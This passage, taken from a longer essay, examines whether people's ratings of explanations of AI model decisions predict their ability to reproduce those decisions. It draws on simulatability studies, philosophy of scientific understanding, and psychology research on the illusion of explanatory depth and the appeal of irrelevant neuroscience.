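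Yet a perfectly faithful explanation can fail the same test. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers it computes with. Nothing could be more faithful, because the weights are the model, but nobody could read through them and work out how it will answer a question. A computer running the weights could. Reproduction accuracy therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and low accuracy may mean that the explanation is false or just that this reader can't use it. (The paper classes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, which is an odd label for a test that a perfectly faithful explanation can fail.)

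The explained model's inconsistency also lowers prediction accuracy. Mayne and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-32B, answer the same questions many times. A reader who always predicted its most likely answer would have achieved only 77.8% of the possible gain.

The opposite failure is also possible, where users achieve high accuracy with an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting reveals nothing about how the model reached its decision. But users quickly learn to distrust the model when they see highlighted punctuation, so they do better at their own task.

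The same trick would help them reproduce the model's decisions. Suppose that the questions are yes-or-no, that the model is right 80% of the time and the reader 90%, and that their errors are independent. If she always guesses that the model agrees with her, she matches it

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

or 74% of the time. If she reverses her guess whenever she sees highlighted punctuation, she matches it every time her own answer is right, which is 90% of the time. Her accuracy has risen by 16 points, and she still has no idea how the model works.

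Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations gave readers (again language models) between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible gain in prediction accuracy. To test whether any plausible text would have helped, they replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the explained model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
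|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. However, the substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were explaining. The substitutes may have identified the real criteria anyway, since different models may judge patients or employees in similar ways, or they may have helped without being faithful. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

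Reproduction accuracy measures how much a particular reader can get out of an explanation, which depends on the explanation's readability as well as its faithfulness. Colin and colleagues compared six methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. A standard automated test of faithfulness deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. They found that methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people than the others, and possibly less.

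### What a better decision is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, criticise both sides. They regard users' ratings and users' ability to predict a model's output as proxies, each only weakly tied to what people need explanations for. In their view, an explanation is worth the improvement it allows in a specified decision. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, $a$ the action a person takes and $u(a,s)$ the value of taking that action in that state. The behavioural value of an explanation is then

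$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]_{\text{without explanation}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Everyone sees the case and the model's prediction, and only the explanation differs.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not performing one scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease (the patient numbers are invented), and doctors work with no explanation, explanation A or explanation B.

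| | Biopsies | Biopsied patients with the disease | Total score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 20 | 20 + 70 × 0.5 = 55 | 0.55 |
| Explanation A | 36 | 28 | 28 + 64 × 0.5 = 60 | 0.60 |
| Explanation B | 50 | 30 | 30 + 50 × 0.5 = 55 | 0.55 |

Explanation A improves prediction by 0.05, and explanation B doesn't improve it. Doctors may well still rate B higher if it makes the model's advice sound more certain.

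The result depends on the values, though. If leaving a patient alone scored only 0.1, because a missed disease was more serious, B would be slightly better, averaging 0.350 to A's 0.344. On this account, an explanation has worth only for a particular decision.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the maximum possible gain. Without information about individual patients, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.50. Suppose an ideal reasoner could use the medical records to pick out 40 high-risk patients, 32 of whom have the disease. Biopsying only those patients scores 0.62, an improvement of 0.12, which is about what Guo and colleagues estimated from real hospital records. Doctors who score 0.55 on their own could therefore gain at most another 0.07, and they gain 0.05 with explanation A.

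Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction adds nothing for an agent who already has both and uses them perfectly. Any benefit must come from helping imperfect people use information they would otherwise miss. I think this is the best argument for testing people directly, because we can't tell from an explanation's content how much a tired doctor will get out of it.

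The reader's task fits the same formula. The state is the model's decision on a new case, and the action is the reader's guess, which scores 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong. The behavioural value of an explanation then equals the accuracy gain. This is what the explanation is worth to someone whose only aim is to predict the model, but a doctor who can already see the model's prediction has a different aim.

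Better decisions don't prove that the content of an explanation caused the improvement, either. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's output raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap.

### Objections to prediction tests

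Prediction tests needn't be very slow, which answers part of the objection that they are slow and artificial. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, with online participants who each spend five to eight minutes. But those participants were lay people sorting images into two categories after studying 15 examples, and specialists would cost far more.

The objection that these tests are artificial is harder to answer, because results from one task may not carry over to another. In Colin and colleagues' study, the best method raised accuracy in the last session from 62.9% to 84.1% when the photos showed huskies and wolves, but none of the six methods reliably helped when they showed two species of fox.

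Another objection is that explanations can leak the answer, but researchers can prevent this by hiding the explanation during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, or by asking about new cases. But the test then measures only whether an explanation teaches people something that applies to other cases. If a bank's model refused an applicant because her form listed her income as zero, that explanation is exactly what she needs, but it will hardly help anyone predict the model's other decisions.

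She may also want to contest the refusal. For that she needs to know the real grounds, and she doesn't need to predict the decision because she already knows it. If the model refused her because of her postcode and the explanation cites her debts, she will appeal on the wrong point. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but add that a faithful one may be too technical to act on. They also want explanations to serve as arguments that people can weigh for themselves, with different models providing arguments for different conclusions.

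Defenders of performance tests can reply that researchers should test these uses as well, for example by checking whether people who see the explanation appeal against more of the wrong decisions and fewer of the right ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves propose experiments that compare people's accuracy, workload and harmful overrides of the model with and without explanations. Such tests work when someone can establish which decisions were wrong. But perhaps people are owed reasons for decisions about them whether or not they use those reasons, and no performance test would capture that.

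In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the current case for evaluation by use. They call research on how models work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside the research. This meaning is broader than recourse and has little to do with knowing which answer to select. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested that the action helps. For explanations shown to users, the most direct test is whether people do their own task better or faster, or rely on the model more sensibly.

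They also object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare their methods only with one another and not with simpler alternatives. They answer the complaint that curiosity-driven research may pay off in unforeseeable ways by saying that they don't expect every project to be useful straight away.

Orgad and colleagues assess understandability separately from faithfulness, so ratings still have a place in their scheme. A low clarity score is a good reason to rewrite an explanation before spending money on a prediction test, but a high score isn't a reason to skip the test.

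## The case that ratings report a feeling of understanding

On a third view, raters are honestly reporting a feeling of having understood. Some causes of that feeling, such as wording that is easy to follow, also help people predict a model's decisions, but others, such as a confident tone, don't. Ratings should therefore predict reproduction accuracy, but only weakly.

How weakly depends on the overlap. Suppose that a share $p$ of the variation in ratings and a share $q$ of the variation in accuracy come from one common cause, such as readability, and that everything else affecting the two is unrelated. The correlation between ratings and accuracy is then

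$$r = \sqrt{pq}$$

If readability accounts for 25% of the variation in ratings and 36% of the variation in accuracy, the correlation between the two is 0.3. If some other feature raises ratings but lowers accuracy, the correlation will be lower and could be negative.

### Trout on the sense of understanding

Trout (2002) gives the philosophical version of this view in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*. Scientists and lay people alike accept an explanation when it "feels right", and Trout argues that this feeling is a kind of confidence, which is a poor guide to truth. Galen presumably had this feeling when he wrongly blamed melancholy on black bile. Copernicus had it too, and wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives to his theory. He was right that the Earth orbits the sun, but his feeling wasn't evidence for it.

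Trout traces the feeling to two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. When they asked the same people to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as better than they had been. Trout also describes a way to show the bias in a colleague, which is to tell him the opposite of what a famous experiment found, that bystanders are more likely to help when more of them are present, and let him explain why this was obvious.

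Raters are open to hindsight bias because they often see the decision with its explanation. If they learn that a bank's model refused a woman with two jobs because her income was irregular, the refusal may seem predictable. If they learn that it accepted her because two jobs spread the risk, that may seem predictable too. Readers who have to name the decision aren't told it first, so they get no help from hindsight.

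As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites an experiment in which people picked the most frequent cause of death and gave odds that they were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1, or 99% certainty, were right only 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

These figures don't support Trout's conclusion that the sense of understanding isn't even positively correlated with accuracy. People were far too sure of themselves, but the answers they were surest of were also right more often. The odds they gave could therefore be used to predict which answers were more likely to be correct, and ratings of explanations only need to be predictive in the same way. Because of overconfidence, a rating of 7 out of 7 doesn't mean complete understanding, but explanations rated 7 could still be better than those rated 5.

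Trout is more persuasive on the opposite case, where people know something without feeling that they do. In experiments on memory for voices, people listened to several speakers say lists of words over several days. Afterwards they recognised the words faster and more accurately when the same speakers said them, but had no idea that they had learned anything about the voices. If readers can learn patterns in a model's decisions this way, perhaps from practice cases with feedback, they may predict those decisions well and still report that they don't understand the model.

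### Understanding as an ability

De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, replied that understanding does matter for knowledge, as long as we think of it pragmatically. De Regt (2015) identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave. For scientists to use a theory this way, it has to be intelligible, meaning that they value the features that help them build models from it. The theory doesn't have to be true, since scientists can also gain understanding from idealised or fictional models.

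The skill is very close to what readers do in a simulation test. As *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out, both Trout and de Regt identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. So neither gives us a reason to replace a prediction test with a rating.

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt argues that science needs intelligible theories because it aims at correct explanations, and scientists need intelligible theories to construct them. If he is right, a physicist who calls a theory intelligible is reporting that she can work with it, and she should tend to use it successfully. The same might be true of a rater who calls an explanation clear.

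A physicist who finds a theory intelligible has usually spent years working with it, while a rater may have spent a minute with the explanation. Intelligibility also depends on the person. A machine learning researcher's high rating may be good evidence that other researchers can use an explanation, but weak evidence that loan applicants can.

### Hempel's thesis

All of this assumes that a good explanation should help people predict. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, gave a reason to think so. In his model, an explanation is an argument. Its premises are some laws $L$ and some particular conditions $C$, and its conclusion is the event $E$:

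$$L_1, \dots, L_m;\; C_1, \dots, C_n \;\Rightarrow\; E$$

Hempel wrote that such an argument gives us understanding by showing that the event "was to be expected". Anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the event. So explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ only in whether the event has already happened.

The standard counterexample, from Michael Scriven, is paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that this patient would not get it.

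Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in 1,000 have untreated syphilis and that 25 of those 100 develop paresis. Someone who knows nothing about the individuals does best to guess "no paresis" every time, and is right in 975 cases. Someone who knows who has syphilis should make the same guesses, so they are no more accurate, even though they know that the risk is 25% for people with syphilis and zero for the rest.

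An explanation of a model's decision can be correct and still not enable people to predict the decision. A bank's model might refuse someone because of a missed payment, yet approve most people who have missed one. Trout makes a similar point about plane crashes. Investigators may find that a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstanding over the radio contributed to a crash, but these are common on flights that land safely. People who read the report may understand the crash quite well, though they could not have predicted it.

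Hempel argued that explanations like the one about syphilis are incomplete, and that if we had known all the relevant conditions, we could have predicted the disease. This defence works better for AI models than for diseases, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input has a complete explanation in its weights. But any explanation short enough to read leaves conditions out, and raters can't tell from the text how much the missing ones matter.

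Hempel's thesis also fails in the other direction, since a falling barometer lets us predict a storm without explaining it. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* notes that philosophers often treat prediction and explanation as potentially competing goals of science. Low reproduction accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it would be if Hempel's thesis were true, though it is still a bad result for someone who wanted to use the explanation to predict the model's decisions.

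### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have tested directly whether people understand as much as they feel they do. The best-known experiments are by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they worked:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
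3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after writing an explanation of it than before. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. This is a problem for questionnaires about AI, which often ask people whether they understand how a system works.

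One possible cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale has separate statements about how a system works and how to use it, but a user who knows which buttons to press may agree with both. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* adds that people wrongly assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. Another possible cause, from *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

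*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that the illusion affects scientific thinking too.

However, a fall in ratings doesn't show that the ratings were in the wrong order. If someone lowers her ratings for the zipper, the can opener and the toilet by one point each, their order stays the same, and the ratings predict her performance no better or worse than before. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, which suggests that part of the fall is a general loss of confidence. If so, raters who first wrote an explanation would give lower ratings, but wouldn't necessarily get better at identifying which explanations work.

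### Irrelevant neuroscience and extra words

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether people can be impressed by information that explains nothing. Participants read about psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. Like a placebo explanation, this addition sounds explanatory but gives no reason for the finding.

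The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

Later experiments mostly confirm the effect. In four experiments with 385 students in total, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that students rated both good and bad explanations more highly when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Adding brain images to the text did not raise the ratings further.

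*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern among 887 German undergraduates, who each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from -2 to 2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones averaged -0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. So neuroscience, if anything, lowered the students' ratings of good explanations. But in an online study with 430 participants and all 18 original topics, neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

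In the online study, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 on a scale from -3 to 3, and bad ones, which explained nothing, still averaged 0.20. Ratings also varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations. A high rating may therefore reflect an appealing topic, which is a problem when researchers compare ratings across different decisions.

Bennett and McLaughlin's (2023) meta-analysis, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants on how irrelevant neuroscience affects people's judgments. They describe the effects as typically small or moderate, and say that these effects "don't lead to objective changes in understanding". The effect was stronger when people judged their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave a jury verdict or judged how convincing something was, as we would expect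 if irrelevant neuroscience mainly changes how people feel.

Explanations with neuroscience in them were also longer, so perhaps people just like length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two by padding the explanations without neuroscience and shortening those with it. On a scale from -3 to 3, the average ratings were:

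| Feature | With the feature | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a real reason | 0.58 | -0.13 | 0.71 |
| Contains neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Is longer | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The padding contained no useful information, yet it raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did, and the two effects were independent. But a real reason raised ratings about three times as much as either. If the effects add up, a long explanation with neuroscience and no real reason gains 0.45 points, which is less than a short, plain one gains by giving the reason.

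People did worse than this sum suggests when they had to choose between two explanations. In a second study, 255 participants usually picked the good explanation, but not when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This happened even though seeing the two side by side should make the bad one easier to spot.

Participants in these experiments did rate better explanations higher, which counts in their favour as raters, but the researchers defined quality by whether an explanation gave a reason. The results also show that irrelevant features affect ratings. Because participants didn't have to predict anything, the experiments can't show how closely ratings correlate with accurate prediction.

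### Features that please and features that help

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists features besides length and neuroscience that earlier research found people like for their own sake. People prefer explanations that give more causes or add an empty label for the thing explained. They also tend to like explanations in terms of purposes, even for natural phenomena that have none.

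Suppose a model refuses every loan applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, and its explanation states this rule. A reader can then predict the decision for someone with debts of 45%. A second explanation states the same rule, but calls the problem "credit overextension" and adds that the model considers many aspects of a person's finances to protect borrowers. Raters may well prefer this version because it is longer and includes a label and a purpose. Readers will predict no better from it, and they may do worse if they start to wonder which other aspects matter. It would improve their predictions only if it covered further cases, such as debts of exactly 40%.

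Ratings can also depend on whether a finding agrees with what the rater already believes. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the outcome fitted their beliefs, and rated the same study poorly when it didn't.

If raters like explanations that fit their beliefs, they should favour explanations of models that decide as they would. Readers can predict such models fairly well without any explanation, so ratings would correlate with reproduction accuracy but not with how much the explanation improves it. The most useful explanation may even sound wrong. If a model favours people who apply before noon, an accurate explanation will seem absurd, but believing it lets a reader predict decisions that would otherwise look random.

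Ease can also mislead people. They can't observe their own comprehension directly, so they infer it from cues such as effort, and they tend to take high effort as a sign that they aren't learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, tested this in introductory university physics courses. They randomly assigned students to either a polished lecture or a class in which students worked on problems themselves, with the same content and handouts. The students who worked on problems learned more but felt that they had learned less.

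An administrator who chose between the two teaching methods by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the worse one. Within each class, though, the students who felt they had learned the most may also have learned more than their classmates. Physics classes also differ from explanations of a model's decision, which people usually read in a minute or two. But an explanation that makes readers work through an example might well get lower ratings for the same reason.

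Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answer to a question with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

These people already knew the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't measure whether length helps readers reproduce a decision. It does show that the preference for longer explanations extends from psychology to language models, and from satisfaction to confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, however, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Wording can therefore give people useful information, provided it varies with something real,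 such as the model's confidence.

### How well people judge their own comprehension

Research on reading comes closest to measuring how well the feeling of understanding predicts performance. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. The researchers then correlate each person's ratings with their test scores. The meta-analysis *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) found an average correlation of 0.24 across such experiments. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*, published in 2026, still reports typical averages of about 0.25 to 0.27.

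Many of these studies use a measure called gamma. Take every pair of texts that differ in both rating and test score, and let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the person did better on the higher-rated text and $D$ the number in which she did worse. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

and the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\gamma)/2$. A gamma of 0.27 means that about 64% of the pairs are in the right order, when guessing would give 50%.

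Defenders of ratings can fairly reply to Trout that 64% is better than chance. If a similar figure held for explanations of AI decisions, a developer choosing between two explanations would do better to follow the ratings than to pick at random. Averaging many people's ratings should help further by cancelling out individual quirks, but it can't cancel out a preference for longer explanations that nearly everyone shares.

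The figure may also understate what people can do. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes research by Thiede and colleagues in which adults wrote down a few keywords for each text some time after reading it, and then judged their comprehension. This raised gamma from 0.27 to about 0.70, at which 85% of pairs are in the right order. Across 28 comparisons of this and similar exercises, the average improvement was a moderate 0.46 standard deviations, so a jump as large as Thiede's is probably unusual. *Metacomprehension*, a review of the field, also argues that the usual method may lower people's accuracy, and presents a newer one with which they judge their comprehension much better.

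Writing keywords after a delay lets people test what they can still retrieve. The delay matters because right after reading, people can often repeat the words of a text without having grasped its meaning. Warning them that the test will require inferences and showing them sample questions also helps. Otherwise they may judge how well they remember the details instead of how well they understand the text.

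Yang and colleagues' participants guessed an answer from each explanation before voting, which was a self-test of this kind without the delay. Researchers could easily copy this by having raters predict a few new cases before they rate an explanation.

The evidence from reading may still overstate how well ratings of AI explanations predict readers' understanding. In the reading experiments, the same people judged their comprehension and took the test, whereas an explanation's raters and its readers are often different people. A rater who knows a lot about lending may understand an explanation that confuses an applicant, and an honest report of her own understanding would not reveal this.

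## Whether a higher rating for one explanation means a more accurate reader

Hase and Bansal's study is set up almost like the reading experiments, except that participants read an explanation of a model's decision and are tested on how well they predict the model's behavior. Their finding about ratings is probably less dated than their classifiers, because it concerns how well people judge explanations.

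### Ratings and guesses from the same people

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten took a second test with different material. After a few exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 predictions remained.

Each test used one dataset and one explanation method. In one dataset, a classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, a classifier predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The five methods were:

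- LIME, which lists five words or details with a weight for how far each pushed the model towards its prediction
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the model will very probably make the same prediction
- Prototype, which shows the most similar known example
- Decision Boundary, which edits the input step by step until the prediction flips
- Composite, which combines the other four

Participants predicted the model's output before and after seeing explanations, on items balanced between correct and incorrect model outputs. Hase and Bansal also chose the altered inputs so that the model's prediction stayed the same half the time, so someone who always guessed "no change" would score 50%. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

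| Method | Reviews: average rating | Reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Incomes: average rating | Incomes: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | -1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

The margins of error on the changes are about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's improvement on incomes is statistically significant. Prototype explanations also raised accuracy significantly, by 9.5 points, in the counterfactual tests when both datasets were combined. Participants liked the Composite explanations on both datasets, but these raised accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points.

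Across the five methods, the correlation between average rating and change in accuracy is 0.50 for reviews and 0.54 for incomes. Neither is statistically significant, because with only five methods a correlation must reach 0.88. A result of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.7 to 0.96. Each correlation also depends on a single method, falling to 0.00 for reviews without Decision Boundary and to -0.01 for incomes without LIME.

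For single explanations there is far more data. In the second half of the counterfactual test, participants rated the explanation of an original input and predicted the model's output on an altered version. Hase and Bansal fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r$$

where $r$ is the rating and $p$ the chance that the person's guess is right. If higher-rated explanations help people more, $\beta_1$ should be positive.

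For reviews (640 data points), a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. For incomes (515 data points), the range was -2.6 to 5.3 points. When ratings were rescaled, a rating one standard deviation above the average was associated with a change of between -3.9 and 12.2 points for reviews.

All three ranges include zero, so the study gives no good evidence that ratings predict accuracy. But Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown that there is no association, and the ranges are wide enough to include a large one. If accuracy rose by 5.2 points with each of the six steps from a rating of 1 to a rating of 7, readers would be about 31 points more accurate with the top-rated explanations than with the bottom-rated ones. At the other end of the range, -2.9 points a step, they would be about 17 points less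 accurate. These totals are rough, because a logistic curve isn't a straight line. The middle of each range is slightly above zero.

The results don't conflict with the research on reading, either. Ratings for reviews had a standard deviation of about 1.85, and a guess that is right about 65% of the time has one of about 0.48. The upper limit of 5.2 points a step therefore corresponds to a correlation of

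$$r = \frac{0.052 \times 1.85}{0.48} \approx 0.20$$

and the upper limit with rescaled ratings corresponds to about 0.25. The average correlation in the reading experiments was 0.24. Those experiments also used whole tests, which measure comprehension better than a single right-or-wrong guess, so people who were just as good at judging explanations would show a lower correlation here. Hase and Bansal's participants may have been as good at judging explanations as other people are at judging texts, and the study would still have found nothing.

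One test item suggests why ratings might not predict accuracy. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". A rater might reasonably think this explains the classification. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the model switched to negative. Anchor's rule doesn't apply to a review without the word "bittersweet", so it doesn't help a reader predict the switch. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 guesses on this item were right.

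The rating question was about the original review, but the prediction was about an altered one, so someone could answer the first well and still have no basis for the second. Readers could also hardly rely on their sense of how reviews work, because a reviewer would not write the altered sentence. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their altered reviews have this problem.

### Four explanations of the same question

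Some items are easy to predict whatever the explanation, which can obscure the relation between ratings and accuracy. Chen and colleagues, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, reduced this problem by comparing four explanations for the same question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained their answers twice, once by reasoning before answering and once by justifying the answer afterwards.

Their basic example is a model that outputs "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to output "yes" for penguins too. If it outputs "no", that answer is correct, but the explanation has led the reader to predict it wrongly.

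To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no question. Human readers then guessed the explained model's answers wherever the explanation settled the matter. Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-up questions that it settles, $h(x')$ the reader's guess for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

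where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an explanation settles six of the ten questions and the reader is right about five of them, its precision is 5/6, or 83%.

An explanation can be precise but cover very little, so they also measured how varied the settled questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions, for example the number of important words they share divided by the total number of distinct important words in the two questions. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word ("fly") out of three, so $\alpha$ is 1/3, and an explanation that answered only these two questions would have a generality of 2/3. Generality had almost no correlation with precision (between -0.01 and 0.05).

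Average precision on the yes-or-no questions was about 80%, ranging from 76.8% for GPT-3.5's justifications to 83.9% for GPT-4's. These models are several generations old. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much they improved accuracy.

Before comparing precision with ratings, Chen and colleagues checked that precision differed between good and bad explanations. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Readers of the forced explanations did worse than chance, presumably because they believed them.

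People then rated the explanations for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and logical coherence. The correlation between plausibility and precision across each question's four explanations averaged only 0.012 (Pearson's) or 0.021 (Spearman's) over all the questions. Choosing the most plausible explanation would have hardly improved precision over choosing at random.

An explanation can be plausible without being precise. For example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. Its explanation was that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. This is coherent and factually sound. But GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, although its explanation suggests yes.

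An explanation that deserves a low rating can also lead readers to accurate predictions. In another of the paper's examples, a model's explanation for answering that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks is that omnivores can use chopsticks. Raters should score this very low on factual correctness. But a reader who takes it at face value will predict that the model will also answer that pigs, which are omnivores, can use chopsticks, and this prediction will be correct if the model is consistent.

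Chen and colleagues argue that noise in the data can't account for the lack of correlation, because different raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at about 0.38. This is good evidence that the ratings weren't random, but it doesn't rule out noise in the precision scores, each of which is based on about six settled questions. Two explanations with the same underlying precision of 80% could easily score 4 out of 6 and 6 out of 6.

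The four explanations were also similar in quality, with only seven points between the best and worst averages. Ratings might well separate a normal explanation from a forced one, where the difference is 45 points. The result therefore gives the most reason for caution when someone tries to find the most informative of several competent explanations of the same answer by asking which sounds best.

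### Eight qualities and the right answer

A more specific quality than overall plausibility might predict accuracy better. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined eight such qualities in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*. People answered a yes-or-no question, read an explanation written by GPT-3 or one of two smaller language models, and answered again. In separate tasks, five people marked whether each explanation had each quality.

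The replies were scored against the correct answer, not the model's. An explanation counted as useful if most people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and 18% of the explanations were. Another 35% left most people with the wrong answer. For the remaining 47%, most people were right both times, so it is unclear whether the explanation had any effect.

Joshi and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts whether a person is right after reading the explanation. It allows for differences between questions, between models, and between people who had been right or wrong beforehand. Its estimates are log-odds $\ell$, which convert to probabilities by

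$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}$$

| Quality marked by raters | Chance of success with it | Chance of success without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 36.8% | 32.9% | +3.9 |
| Factually valid | 36.5% | 33.2% | +3.3 |
| Grammatical | 36.2% | 33.5% | +2.7 |
| Points to one answer over the other | 35.1% | 34.5% | +0.6 |
| Gives away the answer | 35.1% | 34.6% | +0.5 |
| Supports the model's answer | 34.7% | 34.9% | -0.2 |
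| Free of irrelevant inventions | 34.0% | 35.7% | -1.7 |
| Adds new information | 32.9% | 36.8% | -3.9 |

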